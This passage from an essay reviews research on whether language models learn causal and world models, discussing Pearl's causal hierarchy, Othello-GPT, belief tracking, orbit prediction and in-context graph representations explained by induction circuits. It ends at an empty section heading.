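Tiehen (2026), in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, applies the theorem to language models and argues that they can't learn or understand causal relations of any kind. From this he concludes that they can't assert or promise anything, because doing so requires a causal theory of other minds.

Tiehen's example comes from church records in Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. Rain was 71% more likely on a given day if the church had held prayers for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think drought explains both, since long dry spells there tend to end in rain and also lead people to pray. A learner with only the records can't distinguish this explanation from the hypothesis that prayer brings rain. In Tiehen's view, deep learning models have this problem with everything they learn, whatever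 their architecture, because they learn only conditional probabilities. To solve it, a learner must start with some causal assumptions that it didn't get from its data, and standard language models start with none. He acknowledges that this view is controversial and assumes it to explore its consequences.

The weak point in Pearl's argument is the premise that training data contains only first-level information. This is true of the church records, but a physics textbook or a repair manual also describes what happened when somebody changed something. In an interview with Mackenzie (2023), *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, Pearl withdrew the argument in its original form. He said he had overlooked the possibility that training text would contain causal information, and that the restrictions between levels "do not hold anymore because the data is text". Tiehen nevertheless cites this interview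 as evidence that Pearl extends his argument to language models.

Pearl still denied that ChatGPT had a causal model, but for a different reason. He had asked it whether a prisoner would have survived a firing squad if one of the two riflemen hadn't fired, and after some coaxing it gave an excellent answer. He thought it would need the same coaxing again for a question about inoculations with the same causal structure, because it had nowhere to store new knowledge. So the interview supports Tiehen's conclusion, but Pearl no longer relies on the theorem to reach it. He relies on a claim about how well a 2023 system generalised, which experiments can test.

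Many language models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they act and receive rewards. Pearl placed such learning at "level one and three-fourths". A learner that has tried two moves has seen the results of interventions, but without a causal model it can't infer what an untried third move would do, or what the first two would do together.

### Causal parrots

In *Causal Parrots*, Zečević, Willig and colleagues (2023) accept the hierarchy theorem but describe a "loop hole" that text provides. A researcher could measure altitude and temperature in many places and, with suitable assumptions about the form of the relationship, infer that altitude affects temperature. A language model can read in Wikipedia that it does. The model's training data therefore includes statements about causes, and these statements correlate because they describe the same physics. A learner that picks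 up only correlations can thus learn causal facts in the same way that it learns which words go together. Zečević and colleagues conjecture that whenever a language model answers a causal question correctly, it is reciting causal facts it learned this way. The conjecture would also explain why the answers are sometimes wrong, since some texts are wrong.

This plausibly explains how a model answers questions about altitude. It doesn't explain answers about the dax device, because no training text contained the fact that the dax turns the wug. If a language model reliably answers questions about held parts in randomly wired devices, it must have learned something more general than individual causal facts.

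Zečević and colleagues also suggest that "understanding" means learning from measurements, which reading an article doesn't involve. By that standard, few people understand why mountaintops are cold, because few learned it from measurements. Measurements also lack the advantage over reading that this argument requires, because by the theorem they accept, measurements alone don't show which variable affects which.

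### Learning to experiment by imitation

A notebook entry such as "switched the first lamp on by hand, and the second lit" is second-level evidence about the lamps, whoever reads it. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that the data in a scientific paper don't become observational because someone reads the paper instead of writing it. But a notebook about one pair of lamps gives evidence only about those lamps. To handle a new system, a learner has to learn, from reports about many systems, a general method for working out a system's wiring from evidence.

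Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a learner can learn to work out unfamiliar causes without acting during training. Their main experiment used a small agent, with a transformer as its memory, and an artificial system of five variables, A to E. In every episode, a program randomly chose which variables affected which, how strongly, and with how much noise. The agent had five steps for experiments, and in each it could set one variable to 4 or −4 and see how the others changed. It then received a goal, such as maximizing E. During training, it only learned to predict the actions of an expert program, which set each variable in turn, worked out the causal links and chose the best intervention.

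The training rules allowed 1,277 wirings, and D did not affect E, even indirectly, in any of them. In the hardest test, D was the best variable to set to raise E. Each variable had a fixed place in the agent's input and its own separate actions, so the design did not guarantee that the agent would treat a link from D to E like the links it had seen. With its weights fixed, the agent still earned close to the highest possible reward.

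Cruder rules also earn some reward in this task, such as repeating the experiment that gave the highest value of E or setting the variable that correlates most strongly with E. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four such rules, and the agent agreed with the expert significantly more often than with any of them. When they replaced the experiments, in both training and testing, with a period in which the agent could only watch the variables, its performance fell sharply, as one would expect from the hierarchy theorem.

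In a different task, written explanations could partly replace experiments. The rewarded object stood out in colour, shape and texture, so agents couldn't tell from the rewards which property mattered. Some agents also learned to predict explanations that mentioned shape, while others learned from explanations about texture. Later, when different objects stood out in each property, both groups chose by the property their explanations had mentioned.

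The same study tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters that was trained only to predict text. It played a game in which the reward secretly depended on an object's colour, shape or texture, and it could change these properties to find out which one mattered. The prompt contained four worked examples of the game, and in these the reward always depended on one of the same two properties. Chinchilla could then play correctly when the reward depended on the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning.

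The five-variable experiment shows that passive training can produce a method for investigating new causes. It is weaker evidence about ordinary language models, because the expert's demonstrations were far more orderly than web text and the agent had exactly the inputs and actions it needed for its small world. Chinchilla was trained in the ordinary way, but its task was easier in one respect, because it only had to find out which of three familiar properties mattered.

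### Inference over possible systems

One explanation of why learning to predict would produce such a method treats in-context learning as Bayesian inference. Suppose each training sequence comes from some system S, and the learner never finds out which. The predictor that makes the smallest average error is then

P(next | context) = Σ P(next | context, S) × P(S | context)

with P(S | context) proportional to P(S) × P(context | S)

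where Σ adds over all the possible systems. P(S) reflects how common a system was in training, and P(context | S) measures how well it explains the prompt. The predictor works out what each system would do next and averages these predictions, giving more weight to systems that were common and that fit the evidence.

For the lamps, suppose training has made two wirings equally likely: either the first lamp drives the second, or a hidden current drives both. A prompt that only describes the untouched lamps leaves the odds even, however long it is, because both wirings explain it equally well. If the prompt reports that someone switched on the first lamp and the second lit, that result had probability 0.9 under the first wiring and 0.5 under the other. After three such successes, the probability that the first lamp drives the second is

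0.9³ / (0.9³ + 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 ≈ 0.85

The predicted chance of success on the next attempt has risen from 70% to 84%. If one of the three attempts had failed, the probability of the first wiring would have fallen to 39%.

The weights don't change during inference. They have to encode the possible systems and how common each one is, and the prompt supplies the evidence. They also have to encode the difference between "the lamp was on" and "someone switched the lamp on", because only the second kind of report distinguishes between the two wirings.

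Text can give a model causal knowledge through reports of interventions on other systems. Tiehen requires that a learner's causal assumptions not be learned, but the theorem requires only that some knowledge from the second level be available, and these reports can provide it. The learner still has to assume that the new system resembles the earlier ones, just as a person who has handled many lamps assumes that the next one will be similar.

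The formula describes the best possible predictions, but not how a network arrives at them. A network that only counted how often the second lamp had lit would also predict that the next attempt will probably succeed, but its other predictions could differ from the formula's. Suppose all three wirings in the table start out equally likely, and switching on the first lamp then lights the second three times. The predicted chance that switching on the second lamp will light the first should fall from 63% to 55%, because the three successes are evidence against the wiring in which the second lamp drives the first. A count of how often the second lamp lit gives no reason to change that prediction.

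### Training on invented systems

Real training text comes from an unknown mixture of sources, so researchers have tested the Bayesian account on data they generate themselves. *Learning to Learn a Language* (Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich, 2026) describes a transformer with 300 million parameters trained on 150 billion bytes of synthetic data. For each training sequence, a program generated a causal system with 8 to 32 variables. Each variable depended on a random selection of the variables through a randomly chosen equation. At each step, the program read eight of the variables as zeros or ones and output the result as one byte. The network received only the bytes, and no system appeared twice, so memorising systems could not help. The network could improve only by inferring from the start of a sequence how it would continue.

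This network had not been trained on any real language. When Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich gave it Wikipedia articles in six languages, its predictions improved steadily as it processed more text. Uniform guessing takes 8 bits to encode each byte. After a million bytes, the network needed between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. It also did well on some sequences that follow an exact rule. Simple statistics don't help predict one of these, the Rudin–Shapiro sequence, because its terms are uncorrelated at every distance. Guessing takes 1 bit per symbol, and the network came to need only 0.04. On the binary digits of π, it never did better than guessing.

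The experiment shows that a network can learn a great deal from its context without recalling anything similar from training. It doesn't show that the network builds causal models, because the network only had to predict the bytes, not what would happen if someone set one of the hidden variables. The hierarchy theorem does apply here, since systems with different wirings can produce the same stream of bytes, and a network can predict the stream without representing any of those wirings.

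Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, tested small networks on the third level. Each prompt listed pairs of numbers that followed the rule y = βx + u, where the slope β was the same throughout the prompt and the noise u differed from pair to pair. The prompt then pointed to one pair and gave a new value for x, and the network had to predict what y would have been. For example, if the slope is 2 and the chosen pair is x = 3 and y = 7, the noise must have been 1. If x had been 5, y would have been 11. This is Pearl's procedure of abduction, action and prediction, and it simplifies to

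y_new = y + β(x_new − x)

A 12-layer transformer came close to the lowest possible error and needed fewer examples than older recurrent networks. Without attention layers, it learned nothing from the examples, however many there were. Eight attention heads worked better spread across several layers than in one, which fits the idea that the network has to find the right pair first and then calculate with it. More varied training data also reduced errors, including on prompts from a different distribution.

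The network was therefore answering counterfactual questions about cases it had never seen. But x caused y in every prompt, so the network never had to work out the direction of the effect. It had learned the causal structure in training and took only the numbers from the prompt. Miller and colleagues describe the task as copying combined with estimating a function.

### Selecting a system or constructing one

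A sceptic could accept all these results and object that Bayesian inference only selects among existing candidates. The formula sums over systems that already have some probability from training, and a system that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the prompt contains. On this view, a network given the text about the lamps picks the best-fitting wiring from those it already knows and doesn't build a new one.

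If the network's candidates are a fixed list, the objection is correct, and the network should fail recognisably when the true wiring is not on the list. In a fourth wiring, for example, the second lamp responds to both the hidden current and the first lamp. It lights 90% of the time when both are on, 50% when only the first lamp is on, and 10% when both are off. The first lamp follows the current as before, so the untouched lamps still agree 90% of the time, but switching on the first lamp by hand now lights the second 70% of the time. After 70 successes in 100 attempts, a predictor with only the first two wirings on its list would assign a 99.9% probability that the hidden current alone explains the result, and would keep predicting 50%.

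A network might instead have learned the parts, such as "this lamp responds to that one" and "a current drives this lamp", along with ways of combining them. It could then arrive at the fourth wiring without having seen it before. Mathematically this is still selection, because the combination had some small probability from the start. But there are about 10⁴⁵ of the eight-part devices described earlier, too many for a network to store in advance, so it has to "select" one by putting it together from what the prompt contains. In the same sense, a writer selects a new sentence from all those that grammar allows, but we don't usually say that the sentence already existed.

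Lampinen and colleagues' experiment is the best evidence here that networks can do this. D never affected E in the causal structures used for training, so a stored list of those structures would not have included such links, yet the agent discovered and used them. The evidence is only behavioural, and the structures were small. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich's results make a stored list even less plausible, though their network may not have represented any causal structure at all. The objection fits Miller and colleagues' main task well, because their network already had the structure and only had to find the right numbers for it.

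A causal model needs only a new arrangement of parts to count as new, so a network can build one from familiar parts. The objection does succeed against the stronger claim that a network could work out a system whose parts and relations its training gave it no way to represent. None of these experiments supports that claim, and people probably cannot work out such a system either.

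## Tracking the state of a familiar system

The best-known evidence that a network trained to predict sequences can contain a model of anything comes from the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap a row of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, presents the small network Othello-GPT as the leading case for world models. Othello-GPT learned the rules in training and works out only the positions of the discs during each game, though people often cite it to support the claim that language models build models while answering.

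### What Othello-GPT computes

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as A4 or H6, and the network learned to predict the next one. The researchers did not give it the rules or show it a board. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without the games that began with it, which removed a quarter of the game tree. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

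They then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The state of a square is hard to work out from the list of moves, because a disc can change colour many times. Linear probes, the simplest kind, misclassified more than 20% of squares. Probes with an extra layer misclassified only 1.7%, compared with about 26% in an untrained network. But a more powerful probe might have computed part of the board state instead of reading it from the activations.

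Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt. They found that the network records each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. With the squares labelled this way, a linear probe classified 99.6% of them correctly.

Both groups also edited the activations to test whether the network uses this board. Nanda and colleagues added a vector at each layer to push one square from "yours" towards "mine", then compared the network's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc worked even better. In the earlier study, such edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network was applying the rules to the board it represented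 and wasn't just recalling which moves usually follow a similar list.

From about the middle of the game, however, the network often computes the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it may have simpler methods for late positions, when few squares are empty and a larger share of them are legal moves. Editing the network's internal board still changed its predictions in these endgames, so it probably uses several methods together.

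Later work found the same result in larger networks. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on Othello and concluded in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that all of them learned the layout of the board.

### Rules in the weights, positions in the activations

*MetaOthello* (2026) provides a notation that makes it easier to see what these experiments leave out. It defines a game as a starting board B₀, an update rule U and a validation rule V. After a move mₖ, the new board is

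Bₖ = U(mₖ, Bₖ₋₁)

and the legal moves are V(Bₖ). The two rules are the game's structure and Bₖ is its state. Othello-GPT has to work out Bₖ from the moves in its context, but U and V were the same in all 20 million training games and in every test. It could therefore pass all the tests above without being able to build any new structure.

A test of the full claim would have to change a rule of the game in the context. For example, discs trapped along a diagonal might no longer change colour. Othello-GPT would have to infer the new rule from the moves, because its vocabulary of 60 squares can't be used to describe it. If the network could do this, a probe should find that its internal representation of the board now followed the new rule.

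The activation edits resemble interventions in that they change a disc from outside the game and the network predicts what follows. So Othello-GPT may well have a causal model of how the board determines the legal moves, but it would have learned that model from millions of training games.

### Objects in short texts

Language models also keep track of things described in ordinary sentences. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (Li, Nye and Andreas, 2021) gave an early demonstration of this with BART and T5. Some of the texts listed the contents of several beakers and then gave instructions to drain, pour or mix them. A linear probe on T5 got the final contents of 75.5% of the beakers right, only a modest improvement on the 62.7% achieved by assuming that nothing had changed. The probe got every beaker right in only 14.3% of cases.

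Their activation edit is stronger evidence. They wrote two texts with the same starting beakers, one ending with the first beaker drained and the other with the second. They then ran T5 on the first text, but replaced its activations for the second beaker with those from the second text. Neither text described both beakers as empty, but 75% of the instructions T5 then wrote made sense if both were empty. Without the swap, the figure was 38% for one text and 29% for the other.

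BART and T5 can process a whole passage before they generate anything, so the activations for a beaker's first mention can reflect what happens to it later. Most current language models process text only from left to right. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* that such models collect the relevant facts at the last token, once the question is clear, instead of updating a record of the situation after each event. The models also handle removals with a global suppression tag, which causes predictable mistakes. A correct answer about where something is therefore doesn't show that the model represented the whole situation before the question.

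### Finding out what Carla believes

Researchers now know in some detail how a language model connects the facts in a new story. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, studied stories in which two characters each fill a container. Suppose Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The question is what Carla believes the cup contains. In Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers, the answer takes four steps:

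1. The model marks each item by its order of appearance. Between layers 20 and 34, the activations for "Carla" and "cup" contain the marks "second character" and "second object".
2. It copies these marks to the word "coffee", where they sit beside a third mark, "second drink". By layers 33 to 38, this word's activations connect the character, the container and the drink.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their marks to the last token. Attention finds the word with matching marks and brings back "second drink".
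4. The last token holds this mark, but not yet the word "coffee", from layer 34 to layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, a second search uses the mark to fetch the word.

Prakash and colleagues call each of these searches a lookback. They tested the last step by running the model on another story, with the characters in the opposite order and new drinks, where the right answer was "tea". When they copied the last token's activations from that run into the original one after layer 56, the model answered "tea". When they did this between layers 34 and 52, it answered "beer". That answer was wrong for both stories, but it would be expected if the activations contained only the mark "first drink".

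The model answers using these marks, which it assigns to whatever names and drinks the story contains. This is more flexible than an induction circuit, but the last step still copies a word from the prompt, and no step computes what would happen if somebody emptied the cup.

Order markers also don't fully explain how models track items in longer texts. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models with up to 72 billion parameters. When one model was given lists of 20 groups, position alone explained only about 20% of its behaviour for items in the middle. The models also looked up the name given in the question and used direct pointers to the answer. A combination of all three methods predicted next-word probabilities with 95% agreement.

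The stories come closer to testing structure when they include a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", which adds a causal link from Carla's actions to Bob's beliefs. Prakash and colleagues found a further lookback that connects the observer to the person observed. When they transplanted activations from a story with this sentence into one where Bob couldn't see Carla, the model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink. The model therefore takes the link from the prompt and uses it. However, two characters allow only four arrangements of who can see whom, and the general rule that people know what they have seen is familiar from training.

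Two studies suggest that models reuse the same machinery for many such stories. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) found that models use the same internal slot for a belief about another person's belief as for a simple belief. According to *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task* (2026), models solve false-belief puzzles by combining reusable parts. One part is a set of attention heads that detect when a belief no longer matches reality, though these heads aren't specific to beliefs. This reuse makes it less likely that the models are only recalling well-known puzzles, but they learned the parts in training.

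### Good directions and bad detours

Probes and correct predictions can also make a network's model look better than it is. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect 4 in which players keep dropping discs until all seven columns are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, with no information about the board, makes a legal move more than 99% of the time.

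The New York driving directions described earlier come from their study. They turned taxi journeys in Manhattan into lists of turns on a map of 4,580 intersections, then trained one network on shortest routes and another on random walks. Both did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was possible, and a linear probe read the current intersection correctly in 91% of cases for the shortest-route network and 99% for the random-walk network. The shortest-route network also found the shortest route 97% of the time.

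The researchers then forced detours by replacing some of each network's turns with the legal turn to which it assigned the lowest probability. The network trained on shortest routes completed 66% of its journeys when 1% of turns were replaced, and 6% when 10% were replaced. The network trained on random walks still completed 93% when half the turns were replaced.

The difference between them is probably due to the data. A driver on a shortest route chooses each turn to reach a destination, so the network rarely learns what happens after a bad one. Random walks include bad turns, much as a randomised trial gives a drug to people who wouldn't have chosen it. Similarly, an Othello network trained on championship games failed as soon as the researchers introduced unusual moves, while one trained on random games continued to play legally.

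They also tested "compression", or whether a network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same corner and have the same final destination. The network trained on random walks scored 0.50 on this test, where 1 is perfect, and the one trained on shortest routes scored 0.10. Language models also did badly on a version with seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression, when different clues left the same seating plans possible. These puzzles came in the prompt, so they are closer to the full claim than the taxi routes are. However, the result is two years old, and GPT-4 is far behind current models.

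The taxi result now looks less damaging than it did in 2024. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) found that a taxi network's compression score could fall from 0.98 to 0.17 just because the destination was farther away. In 99.8% of cases, a probe could still read the correct corner after both routes. The network represented its location correctly at the start of the test but failed to track it later, on long and unusual routes. A low score therefore doesn't show that the network had no map, although a map that fails on detours is of limited use. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) improved compression by training networks to predict several turns at once.

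### Orbits without gravity

A network might also track a state well enough for its training task but be unable to use it for anything else. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test for this called the inductive-bias probe. Unlike the probes above, which read activations, it examines how the network learns new tasks. The researchers invent a task in which the right answer depends only on the state, train the network a little further on a few examples, and check how it extends what it has learned to other inputs. They repeat this process with many invented tasks. If the network's predictions rely on the state, it should give the same answer for inputs with the same state and often give different answers for inputs with different states.

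They applied it to a network with 109 million parameters that had learned to predict planetary orbits from 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. The researchers trained the network further on examples of this force. If it had learned Newton's mechanics, it should then have predicted the force correctly elsewhere. But when they fitted formulas to its predictions for five samples of solar systems, they got five different laws, including one in which the force depended only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

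The results for Othello were also poor. The trained transformer scored 0.70 for treating identical boards alike, about the same as an untrained one, and it was worse at telling different boards apart. It often seemed to group boards by which moves were legal. Yet its training clearly helped with other new tasks. For example, it judged which colour had more discs with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a transformer without that training. Information about the board must therefore be at least partly available for other tasks, even if the network doesn't rely on it when it has only a few examples.

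*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the failure with orbits to the way the network received its data. The original study had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token, so the network had to learn which bins were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead and added noise during training. A network that could see the last 100 positions then represented the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly, with an R² of 0.998. One that could see only the last two represented the gravitational force, with an R² of 0.999.

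The network that fitted ellipses made better predictions, which helps explain why training on prediction doesn't always produce a causal model. An ellipse fitted to past positions is enough to predict the planet's path until something pushes it off course. After that, predicting the new path requires knowing the force. Liu and colleagues relied on probes, however, so they didn't show that the second network used the force to make its predictions.

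Most of this work concerns what a network has learned in its weights, but Vafa, Chang and colleagues also tested o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on a small task given in the prompt. Each model received 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and had to predict the force at the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor, although Newton's law must have appeared many times in the models' training data. The test used only five solar systems and models from 2025, so it is weak evidence about current models, but it shows that a network with a causal model in its weights won't necessarily apply it to a case given in the prompt.

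### State tracking and the five conditions

State tracking clearly meets the condition of use, at least in Othello and the short stories, because editing the represented state changes the network's answer. The network also builds this state from the context, and the state can be one that nobody has described before. But a new state in a familiar game is not a new causal model, which the full claim requires. Apart from the simple links between characters who can see each other, these experiments don't show whether a network can build new structure from its context.

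The evidence on reuse is mixed. Othello-GPT's representation of the board helps with some new tasks after further training, but the language models that Tang and colleagues studied may assemble only the facts needed to answer one question. On the causal condition, Othello-GPT can work out the legal moves after someone edits a disc in that representation, but only by applying rules already in its weights.

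## How activations come to mirror a structure given in the prompt

Othello-GPT learned the rules of its game in training, so testing for new structure requires a layout that exists only in the prompt. In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) designed such a task, called graph tracing. A graph here is a set of points with connections between some of them. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird", "milk" and "sand", at random on a 4-by-4 grid. There are more than two trillion possible arrangements, even if rotated and mirrored grids count as the same, so a model can't have memorised the one used.

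A program then takes a random walk on the grid, moving at each step to a word directly above, below, left or right and writing down each word it reaches. The language model Llama-3.1-8B receives only this list, which can be 1,400 words long, and has to predict the next word. Its accuracy is the total probability it gives to neighbours of the current word. A model that spread its probability evenly over all 16 words would score about 19%. Llama reaches about 90% after roughly a thousand words.

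Park and colleagues averaged each word's activations in a late layer of the network over the word's recent occurrences. They then used principal component analysis to plot the 16 averages along the two directions in which they differ most. Surprisingly, given a long enough walk, the plot looks like the grid, slightly squeezed at the edges. When the words were arranged in a ring or a honeycomb, the plot took that shape instead.

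Activations can also come to mirror a structure given in the prompt when the words already have an order. Llama represents the days of the week as a circle. Park and colleagues arranged the days in a shuffled order on a new ring. The usual week stayed in the first two principal components, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. Llama's predictions followed the usual week at first and the new ring later.

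### Dirichlet energy

To measure how well the activations fit a graph, Park and colleagues used a quantity called Dirichlet energy:

E = Σ A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²

Here h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The sum therefore includes only the squared distances between neighbours, so the energy is low when neighbouring words have similar activations. It would also be zero if all 16 words had the same activations, but the plots show that their activations differ.

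As the walk got longer, the energy fell and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to climb steeply. Park and colleagues concluded that Llama first learns the structure and can then make valid predictions. They suggested that the network in effect searches for the arrangement with the lowest energy. They also proved that if activations minimise the energy while staying distinct, plotting them along their first two principal components gives a standard drawing of the graph, in which a grid looks like a grid and a ring looks like a ring. For the grid, Llama's components matched that drawing closely, with cosine similarities of about 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match.

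They considered whether Llama could simply be copying. If a copier needs to have seen the current word once before, and the words come up at random, its accuracy after l words on a graph of n words should be

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^l

Llama's accuracy rose slowly at first and then faster. It did not follow this curve or a similar one for a copier that needs two sightings. But the formula describes a perfect copier, which would reach 96% on the 16-word grid after 50 words. On the honeycombs, Llama generally did worse than the perfect copier. Its slow start therefore rules out perfect copying, but it could still have been copying imperfectly. Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026), in *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, plot similar curves for models with up to 3 billion parameters, but treat them only as a guide to when copying becomes possible.

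Park and colleagues also ran a small activation edit. They shifted the current word's activations along the main components to another word's position, then checked whether Llama predicted a neighbour of that other word. On the grid, its top prediction was such a neighbour 57% of the time when they shifted two components and 68% when they shifted three, compared with 17% without an edit. They call this a strong but incomplete causal relationship. The result shows that the model uses something in those components, but they may mainly encode which word is current, which a model that only copies would also need.

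### A simpler explanation

Arditi (2026), in ICLR Blogposts' *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that copying explains both the accuracy and the grid. The mechanism is the induction circuit, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) had studied in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*. It has two parts:

1. Previous-token heads add information about the preceding word to each word's activations. When the walk goes from "apple" to "bird", the activations at "bird" come to include a trace of "apple".
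2. When "apple" comes up again, induction heads find the earlier position with that trace and raise the probability of the word there, which is "bird".

On a random walk, this method can't recall a wrong answer, because every word that has followed "apple" is one of its neighbours on the grid. After several visits to "apple", the circuit can spread the probability over all the neighbours seen so far, without needing a representation of the whole grid.

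Arditi tested this by switching off some of Llama's 1,024 attention heads. To choose them, he gave the model a random sequence of 32 tokens twice in a row and scored each head by where it attended. He then set the output of the highest-scoring heads to zero during the grid task.

| Heads switched off | Accuracy at the end of the walk |
|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 |
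| Top 4 induction heads | about 0.60 |
| Top 32 induction heads | about 0.40 |
| Top 2 previous-token heads | below 0.60 |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | about 0.30 |

After Arditi switched off the induction heads, accuracy still improved as the walk went on, but it stopped improving without the previous-token heads. The grid also remained visible in the plots without the top 32 induction heads, but lost its shape without the top 32 previous-token heads.

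So a network can have a clear grid in its activations and still do badly at the task. This fits Arditi's view that the grid is a by-product but doesn't prove it. Induction heads might use the grid to do the task, in which case switching them off would hurt performance but leave the grid in place.

### How mixing neighbours draws a map

A by-product needs a cause, and Arditi's proposal is that previous-token heads create the grid by accident. The word before "apple" is always one of its neighbours, so each occurrence of "apple" picks up a trace of a neighbour. Averaged over many occurrences, the activations for "apple" contain "apple" plus a mixture of everything around it. In the simplest version, word i starts with a random vector e_i and ends up with

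ẽ_i = e_i + (1/|N(i)|) Σ e_j

where the sum runs over the neighbours N(i) of word i, and |N(i)| is how many it has. Arditi applied this once to 16 random vectors. The plot had no visible order before the mixing and showed a clear 4-by-4 grid afterwards.

A ring of six words shows why this happens. Let their starting vectors be orthonormal, meaning that each has length 1 and the dot product of any two is 0. Every pair of words is then equally far apart, and nothing in the vectors reflects the ring. Each word has two neighbours, so after mixing

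ẽ₁ = e₁ + ½e₂ + ½e₆

ẽ₂ = e₂ + ½e₁ + ½e₃

The vectors for neighbouring words have a dot product of ½ + ½ = 1, because each contains half of the other's original vector. Words two steps apart share only the word between them, so their dot product is ½ × ½ = ¼. Words on opposite sides share nothing, so their dot product is 0. The squared distances, which were all 2, are now 1, 2.5 and 3 at one, two and three steps. A plot of the first two components shows a regular hexagon with the words in ring order, and these components capture 90% of the variation between the vectors. The Dirichlet energy has halved without any explicit minimisation.

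Llama's individual activations show signs of this mixing. When "math" follows "plane", its activations tend to lie between the averages for "math" and "plane". When it follows "egg", they tend to lie between the averages for "math" and "egg".

Arditi acknowledges that this explanation has limits. Real previous-token heads transform the previous word's activations before adding them, whereas the formula adds them unchanged. A single head can also pass on only part of the information. The network has many heads and layers, while the formula has one step. The formula alone also doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear, since previous-token heads work from the start of the walk.

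*Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (Yang, Tanaka and Hu, 2025) offers an explanation for the delay. It analyses a simplified transformer in which some attention goes to earlier occurrences of the current word's neighbours. As the walk gets longer, each word's activations settle to a fixed vector, and each further layer mixes that vector with its neighbours' vectors again. Repeated mixing preserves differences that change gradually across the graph and shrinks those that change abruptly between neighbouring words. In the six-word ring, a second round of mixing would raise the hexagon's share of the variation from 90% to 99%. The words' ordinary meanings fade for the same reason, since they are unrelated to the graph's layout.

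Yang and colleagues attribute the fall in energy to the mixing, which removes abrupt differences. They also reject the idea that the network is minimizing the energy, because it could easily reach zero by making all the words identical, and it doesn't. Their theory assumes the pattern of attention instead of deriving it from training, but in Llama-3.1-8B they found that the kinds of attention it assumes make up more than 70% of the connections.

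The last limit Arditi gives is that copying is enough to do the task. Other tasks require more than remembering what came next. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, Saanum and colleagues (2025) studied artificial sequences with a hierarchical structure, focusing on tokens that can have many successors, as "New" or "San" can in English. When they switched off all the induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse. Induction heads therefore seem to do more than repeat what last followed a token, so finding that a model relies on them doesn't show how simple its method is.

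### Removing the grid

Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism*, tested whether the grid affects accuracy or is only a by-product. After reproducing the grid and finding similar maps for several other shapes, he removed three directions in the activations that contained most of the grid. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while removing three random directions left it at 89.7%.

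Ransome then switched off the top 32 of what he calls copy heads, which left accuracy at 28%. Removing the three directions as well lowered it to 20%, barely above the 18.8% expected by chance. He concludes that the heads account for most of the model's accuracy and that the geometry is a significant part of how they produce it.

This is good evidence against the view that the grid has no effect at all. However, Arditi says those directions contain traces of the current word and the one before it. An induction circuit needs both, so removing the directions would damage copying even if no part of the network used the grid as a map. Ransome also found that the directions changed when the same words moved to different places on the grid, which he attributes to neighbour mixing.

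The two accounts make different predictions about connections that the walk has never crossed. Suppose the walk never steps between "milk" and "sand", but its other steps imply that they are neighbors on the grid. A network that used the grid as a map might predict that one can follow the other, whereas a network that only copied earlier steps would have no such step to copy.

### Two graphs in one prompt

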